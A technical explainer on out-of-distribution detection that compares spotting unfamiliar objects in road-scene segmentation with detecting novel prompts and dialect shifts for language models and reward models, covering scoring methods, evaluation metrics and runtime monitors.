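# Out-of-distribution detection in driving perception and what it teaches about detecting novel prompts

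## How a system flags an unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means noticing when an input to a machine-learning model differs from its training data. Such an input is also called novel, while one that resembles the training data is called in-distribution, or familiar. A model's output on a novel input may well be wrong, and a system that gets some warning can slow down, ask a person or decline to answer instead of acting on a bad guess. Car makers want that warning for objects that appeared in no training image, and developers of language models want it for prompts and replies unlike the training text. The methods for language models are newer.

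### Why a classifier answers anyway

Much of driving perception rests on classifiers with a fixed list of classes. In semantic segmentation, a neural network assigns every pixel of a camera image to one class from the list. Cityscapes, a widely used set of street scenes, has 19 classes, among them road, car, person and vegetation. For each pixel the network computes one number per class, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

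pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A segmentation network gives each pixel probabilities that sum to one over a fixed list of classes, and the list has no entry for "none of these". If a pixel shows a crate that has fallen off a lorry, the network must still divide all the probability among road, car, wall and the other classes. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) traces confident errors on lost cargo, wildlife and debris to this closed-set design.

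The network also gives its answer with high confidence (the probability of the top class) rather than an even split over the 19 classes, partly because the softmax uses an exponential. With two classes, a gap of three between the logits gives the larger one a probability of 95%, and a gap of six gives it 99.8%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

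*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem about networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is an affine function of the input. A straight line from the origin outwards eventually enters one last region and stays there. Each logit then changes at a constant rate along the line, so unless two classes share exactly the same rate, one logit's lead over the others keeps growing and the probability of its class tends to 100%. The theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because pixel values are bounded and no image can lie arbitrarily far from the training set.

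Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that novel inputs tend to get lower top probabilities than familiar ones, so sorting inputs by confidence puts many of the novel ones near the low end. A detector needs only this ranking, so confidence is still of some use even though 91% for noise makes no sense as a probability.

### The four steps

A detector needs a reference for what is familiar, a novelty score that rises as an input looks less familiar, a threshold on that score, and an action to take when the score exceeds the threshold. Two examples can illustrate all four parts: the crate on the road, and a question in an English dialect that is rare in a language model's training text.

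The reference for the crate is the set of training images with its 19 classes, and the reference for the question is the training text, most of it in standard written English. In *Analyzing Dialectal Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) produced test questions of this kind with rule-based software, which turns "She is always studying" into "She always be studying", a form from African American English. The detector doesn't need to look anything up in the training data, and the reference is usually stored only in the weights of the trained network.

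The score for a road image is a map with one number per pixel. The simplest version is one minus the top probability, though researchers have since found much better ones. For text, a common score is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability a language model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Pan and colleagues computed the perplexity of their questions with a separate language model and found large increases for the dialect versions. Singaporean English had the largest increase and also the largest falls in accuracy.

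The system flags an input x if its score s(x) exceeds a threshold δ. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses the same rule with the inequality reversed, because its score measures confidence. Suppose the crate's pixels score 0.6, clean asphalt scores 0.05 and a patch of fresh tar scores 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the crate, while a threshold of 0.4 also flags the tar. Raising δ reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing unfamiliar objects.

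After flagging an input, the system abstains in some form, which means it declines to act or answer in the normal way. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) suggests that a car whose obstacle detector is unsure should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang et al., 2024), the car hands control to a human. A language model could ask the user to rephrase, pass the question to a person, or reply "I don't know".

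At this last step, the system should react to a crate in the lane whatever label the network gave it, but it usually doesn't need to react to a question in dialect. On a benchmark of yes/no questions, GPT-4o-mini answered 87.7% correctly in standard American English and 84.6% in Singaporean English. If a system flagged every question in Singaporean English, about 85% of those flags would therefore be false alarms, meaning flags on inputs it would have handled correctly. The burden would fall on speakers of that dialect.

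Pan and colleagues also report larger drops in accuracy, up to 21.6 percentage points, when they count only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. Selecting questions this way accounts for part of these drops. The 21.6-point drop was for Gemma-2B on four-option exam questions, where its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both varieties of English. A model so close to guessing gets many answers right by luck, and would get some of those wrong under any rewording. All three models they tested were small and far less capable than those of late 2026.

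### How researchers score a detector

With a hypothetical test set of 100 novel and 1,000 familiar inputs, we can count how many of each a detector flags as its threshold falls.

| Threshold | Novel inputs flagged | Familiar inputs flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 50% | 1% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 70 | 50 | 70% | 5% | 58% |
| 0.4 | 95 | 200 | 95% | 20% | 32% |
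| 0.2 | 98 | 500 | 98% | 50% | 16% |
| Flag everything | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 9% |

Novel inputs are the positive class here. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of novel inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are novel. At a threshold of 0.4, 95 of the 295 flagged inputs are novel.

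Two measures summarise performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn novel input scores higher than a randomly drawn familiar one, so a detector that scores inputs at random gets 50%. Connecting the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of 93.5%. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Multiplying each row's precision by the recall it adds, then summing the results, gives an AUPRC of 62%. A random detector would get 9%, the share of novel inputs in the test set.

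The gap between 93.5% and 62% comes from the ten-to-one imbalance, and road images are far more imbalanced. In a two-million-pixel image, a false positive rate of 1% wrongly flags about 20,000 pixels, which can be more than a distant crate occupies. Shoeb and colleagues prefer AUPRC for this reason.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive class. Shoeb and colleagues treat the novel class as positive, as is usual for road segmentation. In the table, that threshold is 0.4 and FPR95 is 20%. Many image classification papers, including Liang and colleagues', treat the familiar class as positive instead. The threshold must then let 95% of familiar inputs pass unflagged, and the false positives are the novel inputs that also pass. That threshold is 0.6, where 950 of the 1,000 familiar inputs and 30 of the 100 novel ones pass,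 which makes FPR95 30%.

So one detector on one test set has an FPR95 of 20% or 30%, depending on which class is positive. On a road, the first figure measures needless reactions and the second measures missed crates. Liang and colleagues report that their method cut the rate of missed novel images from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of datasets. Lower is better under both conventions, so readers can't tell from an improvement which one was used. AUROC stays the same when the classes swap roles, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but AUPRC changes. The detector in the table has an AUPRC of 99% when familiar inputs are the positive class.

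Some papers report FPR95 without naming the positive class in their main text. For example, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) gives figures between 60% and 72% for text in unfamiliar languages.

### Reward models and policies

A reward model, the kind of model that LeVine and colleagues tested, takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers usually make one by adding a small output layer to a language model, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. They train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a labeller has marked one as better. The difference between the two rewards gives the probability that people prefer response A to response B:

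P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Training adjusts the reward model to give a high probability to the responses labellers chose. That probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding the same constant to both changes nothing, so a single reward has no fixed meaning. LeVine and colleagues therefore treat the reward model as a two-class classifier. Like the pixel classifier, it has no output to indicate that neither response resembles its training data. The dialect problem also affects reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated prompts and responses into African American Language and ran 17 reward models on both versions. All 17 agreed less often with the recorded preferences on the translated text, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

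The policy is the model that acts or answers. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the classic way to train a policy on preferences. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, mostly in English. Labellers then ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and these rankings were used to train a reward model. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to earn higher rewards on 31,000 prompts. This last step can create novel inputs for the reward model, since it pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, including some unlike any that labellers ranked. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. Lambert notes that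 preference training is now one stage among several. Developers also use reward models to filter finished responses.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. In Guo and colleagues' example, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

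ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, and makes 40 at 0.6 and gets 24 right. Accuracy in the first bin is 0.8, which is 0.1 below the model's confidence, and the second bin has no gap. The first bin holds 60% of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The same calculation works for a reward model, with the larger of the two preference probabilities as its confidence.

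Calibration and novelty detection are different, though easy to confuse. Rescaling a model's confidences while preserving their order changes the ECE, which measures calibration, but not the AUROC, which measures detection. A model's calibration also depends on the inputs it is measured on. The correction methods that Guo and colleagues tested assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, so a low ECE on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee a low ECE on novel ones.

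### Silent failure

A silent failure is an error that a system makes without warning. One occurs when the network labels a crate "road" and the novelty score is below the threshold. Mire and colleagues found another in a reward model. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the model scored a refusal higher than a reply that gave out the number. When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the reply with the number higher. Both rewards had the usual form, and nothing marked the second comparison as suspect.

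The table of counts cannot show how many silent failures a system makes. At a threshold of 0.4 the detector misses five novel inputs, but the model may handle some of those correctly, and it will make mistakes among the 800 familiar inputs that the detector did not flag. Lu and colleagues treat detecting errors on familiar inputs as a separate task, called misclassification detection.

In AI safety, this concern goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which listed robustness to distributional change as a research problem. Its running example is a cleaning robot that trained on factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office. The paper warned that safety checks which depend on trained models "may fail silently and unpredictably" on data unlike their training data. Its goals were for a model in a new setting to perform well often and to detect when it performs badly,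 so that it can act conservatively or ask a human. It also cautioned against methods that assume the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer doesn't. Nobody can test that assumption without labelled data from the new setting, so methods that rely on it could also fail without warning.

Hendrycks and Gimpel took up the complaint later that year, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Nearly a decade later, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) still objected that existing work connected the two fields by informal analogy, without mathematically linking their definitions.

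## What counts as novel on a road and in a prompt

Anything on the road that fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes usually counts as OOD. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis et al., 2021) turned this rule into pixel labels for a public benchmark. In its anomaly dataset of 100 street photographs, a pixel is "not anomaly" if it fits a Cityscapes class, and "anomaly" if it shows something like an animal or an unknown kind of vehicle. A third label, "void", covers background water, mountains, street lights and ambiguous cases. The scoring skips void pixels. *OoDIS* (2024), a benchmark that merges this dataset with two others, keeps the three-way division and gives a deer and a cardboard box as typical anomalies.

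This reference consists of class definitions, not the training images, so Chan and colleagues count a car as familiar even if its colour appears in no training image. The definitions are also imprecise, and it is hard to say whether a van or a rickshaw counts as a car. LostAndFound, an earlier set of German street scenes, mistakenly labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both. Chan and colleagues removed those images and some with invalid labels, which cut the test set from 1,203 images to 1,043.

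Shoeb and colleagues define an anomaly as a rare instance within a known distribution, such as an atypical vehicle, and an OOD object as something from a category that was absent from training. A network can correctly label an odd-looking vehicle "car", but it has no correct label for a crate if its training categories didn't include one. Chan and colleagues use "anomaly" for what Shoeb and colleagues call an OOD object.

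A semantic shift occurs when a kind of thing never seen in training appears, such as a sleigh on the road. A domain shift occurs when familiar things appear under new conditions, such as the same road at night. Domain shift is most often formalized as covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y | x), stays the same.

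Road benchmarks often contain both new objects and a domain shift but treat only the objects as novel. Chan and colleagues' obstacle dataset has 327 images, some of which show snow, dirty roads or night scenes. Shoeb and colleagues describe its domain shift from Cityscapes as significant, whereas LostAndFound matches Cityscapes in lighting, camera settings and location. If a novelty score rises across a whole snowy road, every road pixel is a potential false alarm. Chan and colleagues excluded another 85 images of night and extreme weather from their experiments because the domain shift was so large.

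### From "is this novel?" to "is this road?"

The obstacle dataset avoids the fuzzy class borders by labeling areas as drivable or non-drivable instead of by class. Any object surrounded by road is an obstacle, whether or not its class is on the Cityscapes list, and everything outside the road is void. A patch of fresh tar counts as "not obstacle", because the drivable label includes stretches that look different from the rest of the road. About 39% of the pixels are drivable road and 0.12% are obstacles, so on average roughly 60% of each image is void and doesn't count toward the score.

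The reference shrinks from 19 classes to one, the road. Whether a van is a kind of car no longer matters, because both are obstacles. Shoeb and colleagues point out that this reduces OOD segmentation to separating foreground from background, and some methods exploit this by learning what road looks like.

A separate system must find the road first, though, and in practice it is often another neural network. If it draws the road's edge around a crate, leaving the crate outside, the obstacle detector never checks it. The detector also doesn't check a deer on the verge until the deer steps onto the asphalt. Shoeb and colleagues leave open whether it is more efficient to find the road first or to use one segmentation network that can detect unfamiliar objects anywhere.

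The dataset can't fully test the new question either. Chan and colleagues chose obstacles that also fall outside the Cityscapes classes, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, so a detector that finds only unfamiliar objects could score well even if it would miss a familiar one in the lane.

### Novelty or error

A vehicle needs protection from wrong outputs, whatever kind of input causes them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should therefore judge detectors by the errors they catch. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs x on which its output matches the correct answer Ω(x):

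D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

An ideal error detector rejects everything outside this set, while an ideal novelty detector rejects everything outside the training distribution. The novelty detector therefore rejects good outputs when the model handles novel inputs well, and misses errors the model makes on familiar inputs. The scope also depends on the model, so retraining can change which inputs an error detector should flag even if the training data stays the same.

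Guérin and colleagues add that where the training distribution ends is a matter of choice. They brightened a set of small photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. These figures don't identify a step at which the photographs become novel.

The main experiment used three image datasets as familiar data and paired each with nine novel sets. Three contained classes the model had never seen, three had blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three had adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a model fail. With two network designs, this gave 54 test cases. The researchers then used the known labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector and measured how many of the model's errors it caught. On the sets with unseen classes, its median recall of errors was below 93%, so it missed more than 7% of the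 errors in at least half of those cases. Recall was even lower for altered images and attacks, where the detector also rejected many correct outputs.

The 7% depends on how many novel images a test contains. Suppose a classifier is right on 93.7% of 10,000 familiar images and wrong on all 10,000 images from unseen classes. It makes 10,630 errors, and a perfect novelty detector would catch 94% of them. With only 1,000 novel images, the same detector would catch 61% of the errors. Unfamiliar objects are rare on real roads, so novelty detection may catch a much smaller share of errors there than in a balanced test.

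Guérin and colleagues also compared six existing detectors and found that they ranked differently for detecting novelty than for detecting errors. Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose internal features lie outside boxes drawn around those of the training data, clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for novelty. Networks can also make errors on their training data. One misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and removing such images before fitting Outside-the-Box raised the method's average recall of errors from 75% to 77%, with precision still about 68%. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of threshold selection, targets errors partly because this avoids defining "out of distribution".

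#### Detectors that do not measure novelty

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that even if novelty is the right target, the usual detectors don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. A confidence score measures how unsure a classifier is about which known label to assign, and a feature-based score measures how far the input's internal features lie from those of the training data.

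A network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart did so with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, a common feature-based score separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The network had learned the features that distinguish cats from vehicles, and dogs share most of them. Confidence can also be low on familiar inputs. Some photographs in ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, fit more than one label because they show several objects. Confidence scores separated these photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 60%.

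Adding a class for "anything else" does not reliably catch novel inputs. Li and colleagues tried it with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The classifier put bottles and cans in that class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The researchers name driving as a setting where novel inputs are different each time, so nobody can collect representative examples. Larger models trained on more images did better, but even the largest they tested had an error of more than 5% that no score based on its features could remove.

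A perfect statistical model of the familiar data would not solve the problem either. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. By Bayes' rule, the best novelty score is the ratio of the two densities:

p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar) = exp(2x − 2)

This ratio rises with x, from about 0.002 at x = −2 to about 7.4 at x = 2. The density of the familiar data is the same at both points, so a detector that uses only that density gives them the same novelty score. The best score depends on where the novel inputs lie, which the training data doesn't show.

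Part of this criticism is weaker when the goal is to detect errors rather than novelty. Low confidence on a photograph with several plausible labels is a poor sign of novelty, but it may be a reasonable sign that the chosen label is wrong. Li and colleagues want developers to decide whether they need detection at all. For noisy images or scans from a different hospital, a model that handles them correctly is usually more useful than one that flags them.

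#### Errors that matter to the vehicle

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) ask in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* which of a model's errors cause the whole robot to fail. In one of their examples, a delivery drone is unlikely to crash if its vision network misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed, but it may crash at once if the network misses a nearby tree. A detector that treats all of the network's errors alike would therefore misjudge the risk.

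Time also matters, because errors can come in runs. Developers typically train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips and kinds of weather, but a car may meet only fog on a single trip and make one error after another. Ten missed detections in a row may be dangerous even where a single one would be harmless, so Sinha and colleagues ask how a monitor could recognise such a run before it causes a failure. Their paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much a system-level monitor would help.

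#### The shortage of labelled errors

Judging a detector by errors requires labelled errors. Guérin and colleagues consider these easy to get because researchers already have labelled datasets, but those datasets don't include things that nobody has photographed. Shoeb and colleagues note that developers often lack enough labelled OOD objects even to set a threshold. An error detector can learn from correct outputs alone, as Outside-the-Box does, but its behaviour far from the training data is then uncertain.

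Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested this on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. Guérin is one of the researchers. They built three monitors, each with its own reference:

- The operating-conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain, the written conditions in which the system is meant to work.
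- The novelty monitor compares four simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images.
- The error monitor compares the network's internal values with those from its correct detections.

Only about 64% of the images in the original training set met the written conditions, and the researchers removed the rest.

On 2,212 ordinary test images, the network made a mistake on 20%. The error monitor correctly rejected 4.0% of all images and wrongly rejected 6.6%, while the novelty monitor correctly rejected 4.1% and wrongly rejected 15.0%. When the researchers added a small amount of random noise to the images, the network failed on 31.9%. The error monitor correctly rejected only 3.9% of all images. The novelty monitor caught every failure, but it also rejected nearly all the images the network got right (67.9% of the total, out of 68.1%).

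The experiment used images of runways, not roads, and its monitors were simple. It still supports using novelty as a fallback where nobody has labelled the errors. Where labels exist, it is better to test a detector against errors, because this shows when a monitor succeeds only by rejecting nearly every image.

### The same split in text

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) includes a case in which novel text did not make a classifier less accurate. The researchers trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, then tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. A novelty score based on perplexity separated the Yelp reviews from the film reviews with an AUROC of 98.7%, but the classifier was right on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews, slightly more than its 93.8% on film reviews. Another classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another. Its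 accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on a dataset from a different domain, which perplexity detected with an AUROC of 94.6%. The score separated both new datasets well, although accuracy dropped on only one of them.

This also bears on a language result from Li and colleagues, who trained a sentence-pair classifier on a dataset called MultiNLI. At a threshold that passes 95% of familiar inputs, its confidence scores missed over 95% of the inputs from another dataset, SNLI. The 2021 study found that a similar classifier was right on 80.4% of SNLI pairs, compared with 84.8% of familiar ones. The model may therefore have correctly classified many of the inputs that Li and colleagues count as misses.

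| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Driving: a car in daylight, labelled "car". Language: a question in standard American English, answered correctly. | Driving: a pedestrian in daylight, labelled "road". Language: one of the 12.3% of standard American English questions that GPT-4o-mini got wrong. |
| **Novel input** | Driving: a car at night, labelled "car" by a network trained on daytime images. Language: a Yelp review that the film-review classifier judges correctly. | Driving: a crate, labelled "road". Language: a request for meal vouchers that a flight-booking assistant treats as a booking. |

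An ideal novelty detector flags the bottom row, and an ideal error detector flags the right-hand column.

### References for a prompt

The text classifiers above had a fixed task and a training set that researchers could inspect. A general-purpose language model has no fixed list of classes, and outsiders rarely know what data it was trained on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on disclosure, found that companies are most opaque about their training data and computing resources. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the 2025 index changed some criteria and added new companies.

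Researchers can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text, usually by checking whether it assigns the text a high probability. But *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that texts inside and outside the training data can have overlapping scores. A model may assign a passage a high probability because it trained on the passage or because the passage is easy to predict.

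One way around this is to train a new model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories generated by GPT-4, and then added typos to some of the words. The original stories should contain essentially no typos, so the altered text was novel to that model beyond reasonable doubt. This gives a clean reference, but only for a toy model. *OODBench* (2026) works with existing models that take both images and text, and measures how far its test data overlaps with their training data, which is possible only if developers disclose that training data.

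Without such access, much depends on how a prompt is supposed to be new. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on new material, covers new languages, topics, tasks, time periods and combinations of familiar parts. Prompts can also be new in format. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports sharp drops in performance when the task, length or format changed, both in models trained under controlled conditions and in large language models of the time. The researchers could be sure what the training data had left out only for the controlled models.

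Date gives the most exact reference point for novelty, because a developer knows when its data collection ended. Anything that happened later is new to the model unless someone supplies it. But a prompt may not show that its answer depends on a later event. "Who is the prime minister?" looks the same before and after an election, so a detector that examines only the wording will miss the change.

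A prompt's language and format can also be usefully compared with the training data. Software can identify the language of most prompts, and a developer can count how much of its training text is in that language, though dialects make the boundaries between languages less clear. Length and layout are easy to compare with those of a sample of training prompts.

A new topic is harder to identify, because no precise line separates one domain of text from another. New combinations are harder still, because almost any prompt of several sentences is one, and a detector that counted them all as novel would flag nearly everything. Images raise the same difficulty. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding that even ordinary test images almost never lie between training images in the mathematical sense, and conclude that only the training images are unambiguously familiar.

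A reward model's preference data is a better reference because it is finite and the developer has all of it. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model, for example, was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts, few enough to search. The 2022 review notes that researchers who can't check test data against the original training text can still check it against the fine-tuning data, but few do. For a reward model, the comparison has to include responses as well as prompts, because reinforcement learning can produce unfamiliar responses to familiar prompts. The comparison is still only a rough guide to reliability, because the reward model starts out as a language model trained on far more text and may be reliable on some prompts that have no counterpart in the preference data.

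A product with a narrow purpose doesn't need training data as its reference. The developer of a flight-booking assistant can write down what the assistant is for, much as engineers write down an operational design domain, and test whether each request fits that description. A request for meal vouchers doesn't fit, even if the topic appeared often in the underlying model's training data. As with the road surface, the test is whether something belongs to one known category. This check can't catch mistakes on requests that fit the description, such as a booking made for the wrong day.

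## Scoring unfamiliar objects in road images

However a developer defines novelty, the detector must assign each pixel a score that is higher on an unfamiliar object, such as a crate, than on the road around it. The scores that take the least computation come directly from the segmentation network's output. Others require several networks, a model of the training data, a redrawn copy of the image, or a network that predicts whole regions.

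### Softmax, entropy, maximum logit and energy

Four scores use only the logits zₖ that the network already computes for a pixel, or the softmax probabilities pₖ that follow from them. In each formula, a higher value means a less familiar pixel:

- Maximum softmax: 1 − maxₖ pₖ
- Entropy: −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ
- Maximum logit: −maxₖ zₖ
- Energy: −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score is the maximum softmax probability. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing softmax confidence with energy, which requires no retraining.

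Suppose a network has three classes, road, car and truck, and gives clean asphalt the logits 10, 4 and 2. Their exponentials are about 22,026, 55 and 7, which sum to 22,088. The top probability is 22,026 / 22,088 = 0.997, and the energy is −log 22,088 = −10.0. A pixel on the crate gets the logits 5, −1 and −3. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 0.37 and 0.05, so the top probability is again 0.997, but the energy rises to −5.0.

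| Pixel | Logits (road, car, truck) | Maximum softmax | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean asphalt | 10, 4, 2 | 0.003 | 0.02 | −10 | −10.0 |
| Crate | 5, −1, −3 | 0.003 | 0.02 | −5 | −5.0 |
| Van | 1, 9, 9 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −9 | −9.7 |

Each of the crate pixel's logits is 5 lower than the asphalt pixel's logit for the same class. Softmax depends only on the differences between a pixel's logits, so it gives both pixels the same probabilities, and no score computed from those probabilities alone can separate them. Maximum logit and energy also depend on the size of the logits, so they rank the crate as less familiar.

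The van shows the opposite mistake. Its logits for car and truck are both high, so softmax splits the probability between them, and maximum softmax and entropy both rank the van pixel as the most suspicious of the three. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025), a survey of these methods, gives this competition between similar classes as the reason for using maximum logit instead.

Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of softmax confidence, the top class probability, equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a larger top logit, so much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs cancels in the sum. In one of their examples, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) gave a familiar photograph a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and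 −7.11.

At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the energy score cut the share of novel images accepted as familiar from 51% to 33%, averaged across six sets of novel images. But on pictures of textures, AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

Energy also has a weaker justification than the example suggests, because familiar inputs tend to have low energy but training doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs by raising the logit of the correct class. But the usual training loss depends only on softmax probabilities, which don't change when a constant is added to all of an input's logits, so the loss doesn't fix the logits' overall level. Typical logits also differ between classes, which makes a single threshold on the maximum logit awkward. Zhao and colleagues describe a variant, standardized max logits, that subtracts each class's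 mean and divides by its standard deviation.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

The van's high entropy comes from ambiguity, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. The network may have trained on thousands of vans and still be unable to tell which label a person would choose. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, meaning the training data doesn't determine the right answer. A novelty detector needs to measure epistemic uncertainty, but Shoeb and colleagues point out that predictive entropy, the entropy of the final prediction, adds the two together.

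Several networks can help to separate them. An ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network by running it repeatedly on the same image, with a different random selection of its units switched off each time. Both give M sets of probabilities for a pixel, whose average is p̄, and the entropy H of that average splits into two parts:

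H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + mutual information

The average entropy of the separate predictions measures ambiguity. Mutual information is what remains, and it measures disagreement between the networks.

Suppose two networks each classify two pixels, one on a van and one on a strange trailer. On the van, both networks give car and truck 50% each. On the trailer, one network gives car 99% and the other gives truck 99%. The averaged prediction is 50/50 for both pixels, so predictive entropy is 0.69 for both. The average entropy of the separate predictions is 0.69 on the van and 0.06 on the trailer. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus this average, so it is 0 on the van and about 0.64 on the trailer.

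Mutual information fails when the networks all make the same mistake. If every member of the ensemble confidently labels the crate "road", they agree and the score is zero. This can easily happen because they all trained on the same images with the same closed list of classes. Shoeb and colleagues add that the two kinds of uncertainty are often strongly correlated in practice and hard to separate. Repeated runs are also slow. Chan and colleagues measured 19.7 seconds per image for Monte Carlo dropout and 1.2 seconds for maximum softmax on the same graphics card, though with different networks.

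### Density models

A density model learns from familiar data alone how densely that data fills each part of the input space. Its output for an input x is the density p(x), and −log p(x) seems a natural novelty score. One common type, the normalizing flow, is a reversible network f that maps each input to a point z = f(x), where the familiar data should follow a simple distribution such as a normal distribution. The density follows from the change-of-variables formula:

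log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on pictures of house numbers, which are unlike anything in the training set. They measured −log₂ p(x) per colour value, so a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the flow assigned the house numbers a higher density by about 3,300 bits per image. Images of a single colour had an even higher density, at 0.59 bits per value. Two other types of density model also assigned higher density to the house numbers, and averaging five flows didn't help.

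This can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose an image has 3,072 independent values, and in familiar images each value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Foreign images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes them nearly uniform grey. Under a perfect model of the familiar images, the average log density per value is −½ log 2π − ½σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the values in the images being scored. This gives −1.42 for familiar images and −0.92 for foreign ones. The foreign images score as more familiar because they lie close to the peak of the density.

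Almost no familiar image would fall near that peak, though. Familiar images lie about √3072 ≈ 55 from the centre, while the grey images lie about 5.5 away. The density near the peak is very high, but the region is so small that it contains practically none of the probability. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) uses this distinction between density and probability to build a detector that accepts an input only if it has high density and lies in a region with a non-negligible share of the probability.

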